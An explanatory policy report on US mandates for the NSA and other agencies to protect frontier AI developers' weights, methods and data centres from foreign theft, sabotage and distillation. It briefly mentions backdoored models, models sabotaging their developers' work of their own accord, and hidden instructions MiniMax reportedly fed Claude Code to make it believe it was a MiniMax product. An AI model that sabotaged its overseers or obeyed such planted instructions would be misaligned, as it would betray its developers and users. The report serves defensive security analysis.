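# Government mandates for intelligence agencies to protect private AI developers from cyber threats

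## What is being protected, and which agencies could protect it?

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Foreign governments would like to copy or damage these frontier developers' technology, and several governments are deciding whether their intelligence agencies should have to help defend it. In the United States, a law of December 2025 required the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and secures the government's most sensitive systems, to write security guidance against the theft of AI technology. Bills and presidential directives of 2026 go further. A legal duty of this sort is called a mandate, as distinct from a permission, which an agency can choose not to use.

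### What a frontier developer holds

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the safeguards that the developer put around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to this summary, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to get at the weights and sets out five levels of security to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded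 states.

Weights are files, so a company can help protect them by keeping them on a few guarded servers. The methods that produced them are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these methods as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply during training (a better architecture, a better way to clean data), some afterwards (tuning a model on human ratings of its answers), and some when the model is running (ways to make it faster or cheaper). They exist as code on laptops, in internal documents and chat messages, and in researchers' heads.

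A country short of chips could make up part of the gap by stealing AI developers' algorithms. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so the same hardware could do nearly three times as much each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached performance competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks with reportedly about a tenth of the computing and budget. The budget comparison needs some care, because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and outside analysts put its total hardware spending above $500 million.

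Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method has to be applied before it is useful. The method is nearly worthless to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a capable rival can use it to improve every model it trains from then on. For example, someone who stole the technique of training on human feedback before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have used the technique to make each of their own models more usable.

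Because so much of this knowledge sits in people's heads, staff are a target too, and an agency that guards only computer networks would miss much of the risk. RAND's researchers consulted twenty specialists around a workshop in May 2025, who rated human spying, careless talk and weak internal procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill. Participants thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. These are expert judgements about what could happen and are not based on a count of incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also treats staff as a weak point, and includes vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities among its priorities for the field.

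The last assets to protect are the data centres and the chips inside them. A state might want to divert the chips for its own use or alter them before they reach the developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new governing institutions, would have auditors check that nobody has tampered with AI chips, including their secure enclaves, the sealed-off areas that keep code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

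### Theft, sabotage and distillation

Stealing model weights or methods usually means copying them, which leaves the originals in place, so the victim may never notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights. But thefts that companies failed to detect or chose not to disclose would not appear in the public record.

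Sabotage means damaging the asset or secretly changing it. An attacker might wreck a data centre, corrupt training data, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and of models with concealed loyalties, describes a defence in which the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, signs it, and periodically checks that the weights in use still match. This detects changes made after approval but not a backdoor introduced during training, because the fingerprint would then be of the corrupted model. Writers on AI safety also use "sabotage" for a model that undermines its developer's work of its own accord, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) does, which can happen without a foreign power's involvement.

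Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the model's answers, which the developer sells to the public, and not its weights. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers, shared premium subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

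The three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale, the evasion of geographic restrictions and the breach of the sellers' terms of use. Distillation requires a different defense from theft because even perfect server security would not stop it, and the evidence is in customers' accounts and queries rather than in the internal systems where defenders would look for an intruder.

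### Four grades of duty

Protecting AI companies could mean several different jobs. The lightest is writing guidance, in which an agency studies the threat and publishes advice that companies can follow or ignore. The distillation advisory is partly guidance, since it recommends countermeasures. Public guidance is limited because the accused companies can read it too, and this advisory is marked for sharing without restriction.

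An agency could instead have to share threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave. This is more specific than guidance and goes stale faster. Much of it is secret, so the agency has to decide which people at which companies can receive it. Gekker and colleagues interviewed and convened more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among possible priorities for AI security. First was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. (Some of the study's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from several of its other recommendations.)

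A heavier duty is to provide defensive services, in which the agency's own staff or tools work on a company's behalf. They might filter malicious traffic, test the company's defences or help to remove an intruder. The NSA already offers free cybersecurity services to military contractors. The agency has to spend money on each company it serves, and many services require it to see some of what happens in the company's systems. A few services are hard to buy privately at any price. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting of personnel in their top two security levels, and think companies might be unable to achieve some measures at those levels without government help.

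Binding standards put the duty on the company, while the agency writes the rules or checks compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers should have to tell the government what physical and cyber protections they use. The requirements could grow stricter as models improved, and training runs that broke the rules should stop. US policy has instead leaned towards voluntary arrangements, which President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity favours. The order also expressly disclaims any power to require licences for developing or distributing models, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

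### "Shall", "may" and how the words become law

The strength of any of these duties in an American statute depends first on whether Congress writes "shall" or "may". A director of the NSA who "shall" give threat intelligence to frontier developers has to do it, while one who "may" can decline because staff are short or the secrets are too sensitive. Even so, "may" is useful because it settles doubts about whether an agency can use its staff and money for the task.

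Even a law that says "shall" can require little. "Shall, to the extent practicable" gives the agency considerable discretion, and "shall submit a report on sharing threat intelligence" requires only a report, not any sharing. The subject of the sentence also matters. If a law says an agency "shall" develop guidance for voluntary use, the agency must write the guidance, but companies don't have to follow it.

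Congress commonly places such duties in the intelligence authorization act, the yearly law that sets duties and limits for the intelligence agencies. The House and Senate intelligence committees each draft a version, usually with a classified annex, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president signs it. Because the act often struggles to pass alone, congressional leaders tend to fold it into the much larger defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Mandatory language in a committee's draft therefore has no legal force yet, and negotiators can soften or drop it late in the process. Funding comes from separate appropriations acts, so an agency can receive a new duty but no new staff.

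### The agencies

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, both breaks into foreign communications and defends American ones, two missions that conflict a little. In October 2019 it set up a Cybersecurity Directorate to connect its knowledge of foreign hackers more closely with its defensive work. This combination is the main appeal of having the NSA protect AI developers, because the people who watch foreign hackers may learn what those hackers are after.

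The NSA describes its defensive mission as preventing and eradicating threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defence industrial base. National security systems are government computer systems that handle classified, intelligence or military work, and the defence industrial base is the set of companies that supply the military. A frontier developer's training cluster is neither a government system nor, in itself, part of the military supply chain, so the mission does not by itself extend to it, however valuable its contents.

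The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency works with industry, offers free services to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon qualifies as a contractor, but an equally important developer with neither a contract nor such access does not qualify.

The NSA's AI Security Center sits inside the same centre. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it on 28 September 2023. According to Joint Base San Antonio, it would consolidate the NSA's various AI and security activities and become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. In remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center*, Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and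 he included theft among the dangers. He also warned that America's lead in AI "should not be taken for granted" and singled out the threat from Beijing (Insurance Journal, 2023).

Even so, the office was founded mostly to help the government and its suppliers adopt AI safely. Protecting the companies that develop AI was at most a side benefit. The office's current web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes a broader aim of defending the nation's AI through collaboration with industry and others, but still lists the core remit as national security systems and the defence industrial base.

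The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies. It also advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but mostly cannot give them orders. The FBI investigates crimes, including the theft of trade secrets, and leads efforts to catch foreign spies inside the United States, so it is the natural agency to handle an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

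The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and sets their priorities. The current director, Jay Clayton, is also the administration's AI "czar". Trump named him to that role in October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

CAISI is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, inside the standards agency NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for such testing and says it coordinates with the intelligence agencies on evaluations. In March 2026, its chief of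 staff presented "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" as one of five focus areas, in slides from NIST (2026). But its expertise is in examining models, and it has no network defenders to send to a company under attack.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

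The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the name but keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. Even a simple forecasting program fits that definition, whereas the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order also starts work on a new federal definition, but only Congress can write one into statute.

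Usage remains mixed for now. The State Department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Both terms appeared side by side on departmental websites in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Older statutes keep their wording until Congress amends them, so a law can give a duty to the "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" while the office that must carry it out has another name.

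## Why might private developers need an intelligence agency's help?

Supporters of a mandate argue that a powerful state can mount operations that a company can't stop alone, and that intelligence agencies have secret knowledge of those operations that the company could use. They also argue that because the public bears part of the loss from a successful theft, the company spends less on prevention than would be best for the country. Each claim has some evidence behind it, but they don't all support the same remedy.

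### What a company can stop on its own

A foreign intelligence service can keep trying to steal model weights for years, whereas a criminal gang will usually give up once the effort costs more than the weights would sell for. The service can place a recruit at a developer or one of its suppliers, tamper with equipment before delivery, or stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith said that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of such attackers.

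The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study measure these differences by the strongest attacker a developer's defences could probably defeat.

| Level | Attacker that the defences could probably defeat | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
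| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking institutions, chiefly states | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at level five than at level four. In 2024 the researchers considered level five "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic (2026) quoted that judgement in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework in which it had promised stricter safeguards for more capable models. It warned that the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without collective action, so it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic, a leading developer, evidently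 sees a limit to what it can manage alone, but because it was loosening its promises, it also had a reason to stress how hard they were to keep.

Developers' security has improved since the scale appeared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no company had reached level three in September 2024. By about the middle of 2026, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly that level. Gekker and colleagues gave a lower estimate that July. They thought developers could use private investment to reach level three within about a year and level four in two to three years, but that level five would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies.

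Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designs its protections for model weights to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that chain several zero-days together, as out of scope, and says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard needed to stop them. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but it can't know its rivals' defences as well as its own.

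Anthropic lists ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave its servers. Model weights are very large files, so the limit makes them slow to copy and gives defenders more time to notice a theft. Another requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, because the company removed the caveats on six of them from the public version.

Anthropic also expects protecting its systems to get harder. It keeps adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is helping attackers improve faster than defences are maturing. Attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea already use advanced AI agents, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), a review by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

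Gekker and colleagues list what level five would take: computing facilities on secure sites with no connection to outside networks, help in finding infiltrators sent by foreign states, and mock attacks by government hackers, who have techniques that private testers lack. Only part of this is intelligence work, so a developer could need a great deal of government help but need the NSA for only some of it. For the secure sites, they suggest starting with the Energy Department and its national laboratories, which already guard nuclear material and secrets.

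### What the agencies know

The NSA's particular contribution would be information about attackers. A company mostly sees its own network, and often notices an attack only after it has begun. An agency that spies on a foreign hacking group may learn which companies the group has been ordered to break into and which tools it is preparing.

Suppose the NSA discovers that a foreign service has a zero-day in a popular remote-access program and plans to use it against an AI developer. A short warning that names the program would let the developer switch it off the same afternoon. Without the warning, even an excellent security team would have no reason to look there, because the program would seem to be working normally. This is a favourable example. The agency will often know less or find out too late, and earlier government programmes for sharing threat data have a mixed record.

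The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. The NSA had begun to work with a few developers before any mandate existed. In 2024, it told The Washington Times (2025) that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was pursuing a new effort with selected AI firms. The agency was free to end that effort, which reached only the firms it selected.

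*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) describes a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, where former officials said they wanted the intelligence agencies to do more. The hearing was about threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of September 2001, and AI developers came up repeatedly. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, argued that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier developers because government no longer holds all the important secrets. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI would change how agencies detect human spies. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned that many US states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

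The witnesses gave expert opinion about China's motives and America's priorities, and Defense One reports no newly disclosed theft from an AI developer. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the committee that American counterintelligence (catching and frustrating foreign spies) had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism took its resources after 2001. That is a good reason to ask the agencies to do more, but also a reason to doubt that they could do it well straight away, especially if Congress gave them a duty without people to carry it out.

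### Why a company would spend too little

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's weights are worth $5 billion to it and that a theft would destroy all of that value. The theft would also do $50 billion of harm to the rest of the country by strengthening a rival's military or enabling cyberattacks with the stolen model. The developer can spend $100 million on security that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point.

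The developer's expected gain from buying the security is one per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million. That is half the $100 million price, so a company that looks after its shareholders will decline. For everyone together, the loss at stake is $55 billion and the expected gain is $550 million. The country would therefore be $450 million better off if somebody bought the security, but the developer would lose $50 million if it bought the security itself.

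Economists call this kind of outside harm an externality. The developer would pay $100 million for security only if it cut the chance of theft by more than two percentage points, but for the country, a cut of about 0.2 points would justify that cost. Gekker and colleagues describe the same problem, in which each extra layer of protection costs more than the last while the benefit spreads across society.

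A real developer might have even less reason to pay, because it would still have its own copy of the weights and a foreign thief may never compete for its customers. If the theft cost the developer $1 billion instead of $5 billion, its expected gain from the same security would fall to $10 million.

The $50 billion figure matters a great deal here, and nobody can measure the real one well. In the original example, the purchase makes sense for the country only if the outside harm exceeds $5 billion. The harm might be large. Bengio and colleagues note that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models, and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain legitimate developers. But they estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Stolen weights might therefore give a rival an advantage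 of only months, and the rival would still need enough chips to run the model widely.

Even if the outside harm is huge, the argument shows only that the public should help pay for security or require more of it. In the example, the company would buy the protection if it received a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million. A tax break, a legal standard that bound all its competitors, or a government contract that depended on good security might have the same effect. None of these requires a spy agency, so to justify using the NSA in particular, supporters also need the earlier point that the agency has knowledge a company can't buy at any price.

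Free help can also replace spending that would have happened anyway. If the NSA provided monitoring that a developer was about to buy for $40 million, the public would pay for it instead and the weights would be no safer. A well-designed duty would focus on help that developers can't get elsewhere.

### The record of theft and espionage

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, but other breaches had been made public. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

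The clearest case of stolen AI secrets involves an insider. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 confidential pages about AI while quietly setting up a company in China. The case supports the view that AI companies need better counterintelligence. It is weaker support for giving that job to the NSA, because the FBI investigates insiders, and an insider may leave no trace on the foreign networks that the NSA watches.

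In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had been using its models without permission. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, companies that supply people to rate and correct a model's answers. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The models they could use included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was accessible to them for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out and that the contractors took no weights or customer data. The article mentions no foreign state, and the contractors didn't need a state's skills. Better control of vendors' access might have prevented the incident without any secret intelligence.

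Some people believe much worse has already happened. Gladstone AI, a private firm that worked with the US government on developers' security, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer. It based this view on interviews with researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers, The Washington Times reported in May 2025. The interviewees may well have known things they couldn't publish. But outsiders can't check the claim, and "penetrated" could mean anything from recruiting one employee to copying the weights.

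No theft of model weights has been confirmed, but that is only mildly reassuring. Developers admit that their defences aren't built to stop a top state operation, which would also be the hardest kind to detect. Still, supporters of a mandate rely mainly on evidence of what states want and can do. They have no data on how often these attacks succeed or how many an agency's warning would have stopped.

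### The distillation campaigns

The government has made much more detailed accusations about distillation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought reasoning ability and specialised skills, such as legal work, to train its R1 and V3 models. Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Alibaba wanted better software engineering and customer-service dialogue for its Qwen models, while StepFun worked on coding and agents that carry out tasks. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

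The companies hid behind proxies and resellers, and when a provider blocked one route, their software automatically moved the requests to another. They also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had noticed them and started sending worse ones. They extracted chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, because a student model learns more from worked steps than from answers alone. MiniMax also fed Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, hidden instructions meant to convince it that it was a MiniMax product.

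Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the stated period and long after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek later updated its models under similar names, which may explain part of the discrepancy. This doesn't overturn the general accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the claims about which model was trained on which.

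It is also uncertain how much the Chinese companies benefited. A November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The token count, in the billions, shows that the Chinese companies tried hard, but it can't establish how much of a finished model's ability came from those tokens.

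### Does secret intelligence help against distillation?

Most of the evidence of distillation is in the developers' own customer records, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what an intelligence agency would add.

Developers found a lot on their own. In February 2026, seven months before the agencies' advisory, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns against their models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

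Developers can also make distillation less rewarding without government help. Anthropic has a smaller model shorten and reword some of the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between steps of a task, so that a copier has less reasoning to learn from. It tested its defences by training other models on transcripts of real use. Those models gained clearly less in coding and cyberattack skills, though the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, according to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

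A company can likewise follow two of the three recommendations from the NSA, CISA and FBI using its own data. It can look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and subtly alter the answers it gives to suspected distillers. The third is to share information across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the Chinese companies spread their requests so that no single provider sees enough to recognise a campaign.

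If the NSA knew from its own spying which proxies a Chinese developer was paying for, it could connect accounts that look unrelated from the outside. Better information about who is behind an account would also make a developer less likely to cheat an honest customer by secretly worsening its answers on a false suspicion. However, an industry clearing house could connect many of the same accounts by pooling the companies' records, without using secret intelligence.

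Making distillation harder might also increase the need for intelligence about weight theft. Anthropic expects stolen weights to become more attractive as developers close the easier routes, since a thief who has the weights doesn't have to worry about blocked accounts or reworded answers. On balance, distillation by itself is a weak reason for an intelligence mandate. Theft by a state's hackers is a much stronger reason, because a developer usually can't see their preparations.

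### Could developers hire the expertise instead?

The richest developers can offer much higher salaries than a federal agency, and their security staff work with the newest models. These developers already do some intelligence work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers misused the company's models, and Anthropic gives the groups it tracks its own code names, much as a government agency would. If the best defenders work for developers, an NSA team sent to advise them might have little to teach. A new duty to protect developers could also make the agency's staff more attractive for those companies to hire.

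But a developer that hires a former NSA officer gets the officer's skill without the agency's powers. The officer can't lawfully break into a foreign service's computers to read its plans, and can't bring the agency's secrets or current reports. A company also can't compel a bank to hand over a suspected spy's records. The government can supply intelligence, investigative help and background checks, as Feith recommends, although checks on staff raise privacy problems.

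For the largest developers, then, a duty to warn looks more useful than a duty to send defenders. But smaller companies can't outbid other employers for security experts. Feith warns that a start-up can become strategically important within months, before any national security official has heard of it, and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing. He would offer such companies a named contact, threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments, and would impose stronger obligations only on those that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. Suppliers also need attention. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got in through a vendor's platform, which Anthropic's own staff wouldn't have controlled however many people the company hired.

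## What does US law require of the National Security Agency?

The law in force in December 2026 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by foreign states, and to publish it in some form. The agency doesn't have to warn a developer that an attack is coming, send anyone to help, or talk to developers while it writes the guidance. Congress created this duty in two steps, in December 2024 and December 2025. Between the two, members of both chambers introduced bills to require considerably more of the agency.

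### How the AI Security Center became law

The NSA created the AI Security Center, which General Nakasone announced in 2023, by its own decision, and a later director could have closed it. Congress gave the center a legal basis in December 2024 through the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025, which passed as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Federal News Network noted in *here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024) that the NSA had set up the office more than a year earlier, so the act mostly changed its legal status.

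Section 6504 of the FY2025 NDAA ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center") requires the Center to develop guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques. It also requires the Center to promote secure ways of adopting AI among the people who run national security systems and the companies that supply the military. The Director of the NSA can add any other function that he or she considers appropriate.

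Counter-artificial intelligence here means extracting information about how an AI system behaves, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, an enemy might feed thousands of altered pictures to a program that recognises tanks to find out which alterations make it miss one. Stealing model weights fits the definition less well. A hacker who uses a stolen password to copy the weights hasn't learned to manipulate anything, though the weights are arguably information about the system's characteristics.

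Under the catch-all function, the NSA could already advise developers about theft, but it had no obligation to do so. In an early Senate draft of the same act, *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) would have required the government to brief AI vendors on threats. *Section 505* (2024) would have required the Center to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and to run a research test-bed, a secure environment in which outside researchers could study companies' models. Section 6504 contains none of these duties.

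Writing an office into statute also makes it harder to abolish. Section 6504 has no expiry date, but the Director may close the Center from late December 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the Director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the decision, including the Center's effectiveness and how the agency would use the resources, but doesn't need the committees' approval.

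A reorganisation has since made the AI Security Center's position less certain. In September 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. Section 6504 places the AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center, and the NSA's website still lists it there under its new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. If Rudd wanted to move the AI Security Center under the new AI chief, he would have to reconcile the move with Section 6504 or ask Congress to amend it.

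### The bills for an "AI Security Playbook"

On 11 June 2025, House Republicans Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar and Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the senior members of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

The bill would have required the NSA, acting through the Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending against theft. The playbook would have had to identify weak points in advanced data centres and among developers, list the components and knowledge that would most help a thief, and set out ways to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks. It would also have had to identify any level of security that would need substantial government involvement, and describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government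 facility.

The question about levels closely resembles RAND's five-level scale. The bill also directed the NSA to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to secure models against attacks by states. RAND, which runs several such centres, would have been an obvious candidate.

H.R. 3919 was unusually specific about how the NSA should learn about the AI industry. It would have required the Director to engage with prominent developers and researchers by reviewing industry documents such as scaling policies, interviewing experts, holding roundtables and visiting the places where companies develop AI. These duties applied only to the Director, so a developer could have declined a visit. The bill also exempted the meetings from the law on federal advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings. Companies could therefore have discussed their weaknesses in private,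 but the public would have known less about who was advising the agency.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill. In the group's statement, MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*, its president, Brad Carson, calls the bill a first step towards hardening security at AI labs. The statement cites Gladstone AI's finding that fairly cheap attacks could disable leading developers for months, and independent experts' estimates that the United States is years away from being able to protect model weights against well-resourced state attacks. This evidence that developers are vulnerable is a good reason for the government to act, but it is weaker support for a playbook, because a developer can know exactly what level-five security involves and still be unable to build it.

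The Senate version followed five months later, on 19 November 2025, when Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Both sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In a press release, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Kelly argued that AI now supports defence, infrastructure and much of the economy, so "if it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable." Young said that adversaries were racing to steal the technology and that the bill would give NSA staff the tools and direction to protect it. The bill gives the NSA direction but authorises no money.

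The Senate bill, S. 3202, calls for "security guidance", though FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* used the House's word, "playbook", for that document too. S. 3202 leaves out the House bill's hypothetical government facility but is otherwise broader. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and the whole AI supply chain, including training data and the computers that run the models. The guidance would have to address protecting weights, vetting staff, controlling network access, and counterintelligence. The NSA would also prepare classified material for security briefings to "service providers", a term the bill doesn't define.

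Under S. 3202, the NSA would consult the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, CAISI, Homeland Security and the Defense Department where appropriate. The House bill directed the NSA to review industry documents, but the Senate bill limits the review to publicly available ones, a small change that developers would probably welcome.

### Section 6601, clause by clause

Congress passed neither bill on its own. It instead enacted a shorter provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance"), in the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2026, which is Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate passed the NDAA on 17 December 2025, a week after the House, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The NDAA became law the next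 day.

The two intelligence committees negotiated the final text of Division F. They acknowledge in their *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that they must keep many details of their final funding and policy decisions secret. The NSA may therefore have money or instructions for this work that outsiders can't see.

Section 6601 amends section 6504 to give the Center another function, developing security guidance that defends AI technologies from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". A new subsection sets out what the Director must do while developing the guidance.

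The Director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI technologies, with a focus on cybersecurity and on the challenges unique to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. For example, a company can keep most valuable files encrypted when nobody is using them, but a popular model is in use all the time. Its weights normally sit decrypted in the memory of many chips, where encrypting stored files doesn't protect them.

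The NSA's Director must identify the parts of the AI supply chain, or of a product's development and life cycle, that a hostile state with access to them could use to advance its own AI or compromise someone else's. This requirement is broad enough to cover training methods, chips and outside vendors, such as the data-labelling platform through which contractors reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

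The Director must identify strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from states' cyber threats. These five verbs are the original headings of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies use to organise their security. They also cover what happens after a break-in, so guidance only on keeping intruders out would be incomplete.

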